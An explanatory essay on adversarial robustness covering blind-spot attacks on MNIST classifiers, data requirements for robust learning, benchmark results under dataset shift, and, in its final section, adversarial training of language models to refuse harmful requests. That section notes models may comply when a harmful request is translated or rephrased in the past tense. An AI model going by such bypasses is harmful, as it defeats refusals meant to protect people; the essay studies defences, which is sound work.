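| Shifted position | 56.33% | 53.75% | 60.36% |

One of the adversarially trained networks did no better than random guessing on brightened digits. The networks differed in design as well as training, so training may not explain the whole gap between them. But the adversarially trained networks did about as well as the ordinary one when the digit only moved, so they were not worse at everything. Mu and Gilmer blame the failure on thresholding, though they put the cutoff near 0.5.

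*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops for adversarially trained networks on the same benchmark. The problem extends beyond digits. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 under severe fog and contrast changes.

### Where should the budget start?

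Zhang and colleagues concede that the blind-spot attack allows larger changes than Mądry and colleagues trained their network to resist. But they argue that the limit on changes should be measured afresh from x′, because x′ is still a valid image of a digit even if it is slightly darker than those in the test set.

This is a reasonable reply for a system in use. A scanner might produce a grey background without an attacker, and the system would then never receive the black-background version. The system's owner would want to know how much an attacker must change the image the system receives.

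Adding the two changes together also exaggerates the damage to the picture. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which would defeat any classifier. The blind-spot attack can reach a total of 0.51 but cannot do this. At α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, with the stricter threshold, a white stroke cannot fall below 0.79 and the background cannot rise above 0.51, so some contrast always remains.

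The two explanations are partly compatible, because a filter that depends on black backgrounds is itself a failure of coverage. Nearly every training image had a black background, and the attacks used in training could raise it only to 0.3, so the network was never penalised for relying on this cutoff. The narrow training data explain why the network learned such a brittle defence, and the total change explains how the attack gets through it. But this failure is more specific than the one Zhang and colleagues propose. It comes from one missing kind of variation, and is little evidence of whether the altered digits lie in a sparsely covered region of a complex space of images.

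Zhang and colleagues report no test in which the alteration and the attack share a single budget of 0.3. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, for instance, the alteration would use 0.05 and leave 0.25 for the attack. Tramèr and Boneh ran a similar test, dividing one budget between small rotations and changes to pixel values. On MNIST, their best network's accuracy fell from 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change to 62.6% when the attacker could divide the budget between both.

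Adding a contrast change should help an attacker much less, because it also changes pixel values and so uses part of the shared budget. Every image produced under that budget would be within 0.3 of the original, so it would have been a valid entry in the public challenge run by Mądry and colleagues. No entry there brought accuracy below 88%, so the shared-budget test would probably succeed on no more than about one image in ten, roughly the rate for unaltered digits.

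## Can more training data remove the blind spots?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues predicted that more training data could not remove all the blind spots. They accepted that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, might remove some. But they argued that no practical amount of data could cover all the ways complex images vary, so adversarial training would not scale to datasets such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Since then, extra data has made networks much more robust on ordinary test images, but it has done little to close the gap in robustness between those images and images that differ from the training data.

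The argument is that the number of training images needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If each image protects every input within 0.1 of it at each pixel, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1, then five images cover all possible one-pixel inputs, 25 cover two pixels, and about 10 million cover ten. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would need about $10^{548}$ images.

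Real images fill only a tiny part of this space because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The relevant measure is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images vary. A network also doesn't need a training image close to every input, since it classifies most new photographs correctly without one. The number of boxes therefore doesn't show whether a network could also learn to resist attacks on those photographs.

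### How many examples does robustness need?

Schmidt and colleagues studied this question in two simple mathematical models. In the Gaussian model, an image x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One class has the average image θ and the other has −θ. Each image is its class average plus random noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

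The vector θ has length √d, so a typical pixel average is about 1 in size. The noise level σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

Here, one training example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier multiplies each pixel of a new image by the matching pixel of the example and adds up the products. If the total is positive, it assigns the new image to the example's class, and if negative, to the other class. With d = 10,000 pixels, pixel averages of +1 or −1, and noise of standard deviation σ = 5, each pixel of the example is mostly noise, but the slight agreement between images of the same class adds up across the pixels. For a new image of the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is rarely negative.

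But the noise in the example makes the classifier easy to attack. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can move the total by ε times the sum of the example's absolute pixel values. That sum is about 40,700, so at ε = 0.25 the attacker can move the total by about 10,200, enough to defeat the classifier on roughly half of all images. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise. The expected total is still 10,000, but the attacker can now move it by only about 3,800.

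Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this extra need for data. For budgets that are neither very small nor very large, the number of examples n needed for a robust classifier satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. Images with 100 times as many pixels therefore need roughly ten times as many examples.

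This supports only part of the 2019 prediction. Robustness does require more data than accuracy, but in this model the amount required grows with the square root of the dimension, far more slowly than the box-counting argument suggests, and enough data does produce a robust classifier. Photographs are much more complicated than two round clouds of points, so the formula doesn't give the number of photographs that would be enough.

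The lower limit also applies to distribution shift. The same proof works if an adversary moves a whole class average by up to ε per pixel instead of perturbing individual images.

In the binary model, every pixel is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Classifiers that only take a weighted sum of the pixels again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to become robust.

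Schmidt and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. MNIST networks needed far fewer images to become robust when they had built-in thresholding filters, but the filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Thresholding saves data because it relies on pixels being nearly black or white, and the blind-spot attack exploits this reliance.

They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

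### Progress on ordinary test images

In 2018, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported. *OODRobustBench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), tests several later networks. One that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 without extra images reached 57.2%. Networks of the same design trained with extra images reached about 66%, whether the images were real or made by a generative model.

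In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% with images from a better diffusion model, a model that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. So extra data accounts for a good part of the progress since 2018, though larger networks and better training also contributed.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same set of attacks. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the attack budget of 4/255 was half that for CIFAR-10. Both top networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network's internal features after training, so the latest gain did not come from data alone. Almost none of the ImageNet networks used extra training data. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere.

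The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes a model to misclassify, which equals one minus robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this rate was about 48% for the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD, and is about 20% for the current record holder. On ImageNet it is about 21%. Zhang and colleagues apparently used this rate to place half of the CIFAR-10 test images in blind spots. The same reasoning would now place about a fifth of them there.

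### Does robustness survive a change in the images?

RobustBench takes its test images from the same collections as the training images. Li and colleagues instead tested 706 networks on 23 dataset shifts. Eight were other sets of images, such as newly collected photographs or artworks of the same kinds of object. The other 15 were corruptions such as fog, blur and altered contrast, each at five strengths.

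The attack on each shifted image had a fixed budget measured from that image, as in the blind-spot attack. The new photographs are a cleaner test of coverage than the altered MNIST digits because they are not altered copies of test images, so their vulnerability cannot come from adding an alteration and an attack together.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points on ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 32 points for altered contrast, 30 for fog and 38 for artworks.

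Some of this loss comes from images that the network misclassifies before any attack, so that part has nothing to do with blind spots. The attack success rate leaves these images out. The table gives this rate for four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, calculated from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report. The number before each arrow is for the original test images, and the number after it is the average over the shifts.

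| Extra training images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% → 67.0% | 57.2% → 35.9% | 33% → 46% |
| Real | 91.1% → 73.2% | 66.0% → 42.6% | 28% → 42% |
| Generated, 2021 | 88.7% → 70.7% | 66.2% → 42.8% | 25% → 40% |
| Generated, 2023 | 93.2% → 76.0% | 70.7% → 44.4% | 24% → 42% |

The 2023 network loses 26 points of robust accuracy. It would have lost only 13 if the attack success rate had stayed at 24%, so about half of the loss comes from ordinary misclassification and half from attacks succeeding more often on images the network still classifies correctly.

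Extra images also help on the shifted test sets, lowering the attack success rate from 46% to between 40% and 42%. But the shift still raises the rate by 13 to 18 points, with or without extra data. The better generated images from 2023 added 4.5 points of robust accuracy on the original test images but only 1.6 on the shifted ones.

Sparse training data may not explain all of this increase. Fog hides detail, which brings images closer to the boundary between classes. Lower contrast makes the same perturbation budget larger relative to the image, as it did for the MNIST digits. These images would be harder to defend even if the network had been trained on many foggy, low-contrast photographs.

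Li and colleagues found that, for most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rises almost in a straight line with robust accuracy on the original ones. By extending these lines, they estimated that a network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images would reach only 66% under the dataset shifts on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 71% on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, and 43% on ImageNet. These upper limits are uncertain because the best ℓ∞ network in the study reached only 70.7% on the original images, and the relationship is weaker for some shifts, including fog and contrast.

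The lines also help show whether a remedy makes networks do better under shift than their results on the original images predict. Extra data raised robust accuracy on the shifted images by about 7 points, but the networks' advantage over the line's prediction grew only from 0.3 points to 0.7. Larger networks and most kinds of data augmentation also brought little or no such advantage.

### Training on the shift itself

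A more direct remedy is to include the expected changes in adversarial training. The attacker then chooses both a transformation t, such as a change in contrast, and a small perturbation δ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\,\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(\theta,\,t(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here T is the set of transformations that the trainer expects. The MNIST alteration depends on only two numbers, α and β, so a trainer could cover it thoroughly. But the network would have to learn a different defence, because a fixed brightness cutoff would no longer work on every background.

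Li and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks that Hsiung and colleagues had trained in this general way, to resist combinations such as a colour change plus a small perturbation. The better of the two had a robust accuracy of 41.9% on the original images and 24.8% on the shifted ones. A smaller network with standard adversarial training did better on both, with 49.4% and 30.2%. On the shifted images, the combined training performed almost exactly as the straight line predicts.

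This is weak evidence against the remedy. The networks differed in design, and the averages cover all the shifts, so they could hide a gain against contrast or brightness changes. Still, it suggests that training on a few chosen transformations gives little protection against others.

Preparing a network for shifted images does not replace adversarial training. CARD-Deck, a leading method for handling corrupted images, correctly classified 83.5% of the shifted images, the most of any network in the same comparison. When those images were attacked, it classified 0.5% correctly.

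### A similar argument for language models

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor coverage also weakens the defences of language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and adversarial training strengthens the refusals by searching for the most damaging changes to a fixed set of prompts. A model trained this way may resist an elaborate attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. The fault is similar to a blind spot, since the training set contains too few of the ordinary ways to make the request. But such a prompt is not a blind spot in the strict sense, because the model fails on it without a further attack.

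Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error. Coverage error occurs when the training prompts do not represent the full range of prompts a model may receive, and search error occurs when the algorithm misses the most damaging change near a given prompt. They argue that earlier methods focused mainly on search and neglected coverage, and they cite Schmidt and colleagues on how much data robust learning needs.

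To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues use a text diffusion model to generate varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful response. They keep the most effective prompts and do adversarial training around each one, perturbing the numerical vectors that represent its words.

They also prove a limit on how misleading the generated prompts can be:

$$\big|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{gen}}\big|\le 2M\eta$$

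R is the average worst-case loss over either real or generated prompts, and M is the loss's maximum absolute value. η is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same response. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If M is 5 and η is 0.02, the values of R for real and generated prompts differ by at most 0.2.

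The bound is hard to apply because nobody can measure η for all the prompts that people might write. The bound also describes an average over everything the generator could produce, while training uses a finite sample.

The experiments vary the size of that sample. On Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, the strongest attack succeeded 54% of the time after training with one generated prompt per harmful behaviour, and 22% of the time with sixteen. Hu and colleagues present this as support for their bound, but they varied the number of prompts, not the quality of the generator, which η describes. The result better supports the simpler claim that broader coverage helps.

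The choice of prompts mattered as well as their number. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time after training on sixteen ineffective prompts per behaviour, more often than after training on a single effective one.

Another comparison shows that neither part of the method is enough alone. Hu and colleagues counted a behaviour as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. Adversarial training on the original prompts left 88% of behaviours broken, and so did training on generated prompts without adversarial perturbations. Combining the two reduced the figure to 36%. The combined method scored the same on a helpfulness test as adversarial training on the original prompts, so its improvement over that method did not come from refusing more harmless requests.

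The strongest attack, however, generates its prompts with the same technique that produced the training data. Part of the decline in its success may therefore come from training on similar prompts. The five attacks also do not include the translated and past-tense requests that motivated the work, so the comparison does not show whether the new training protects against them.
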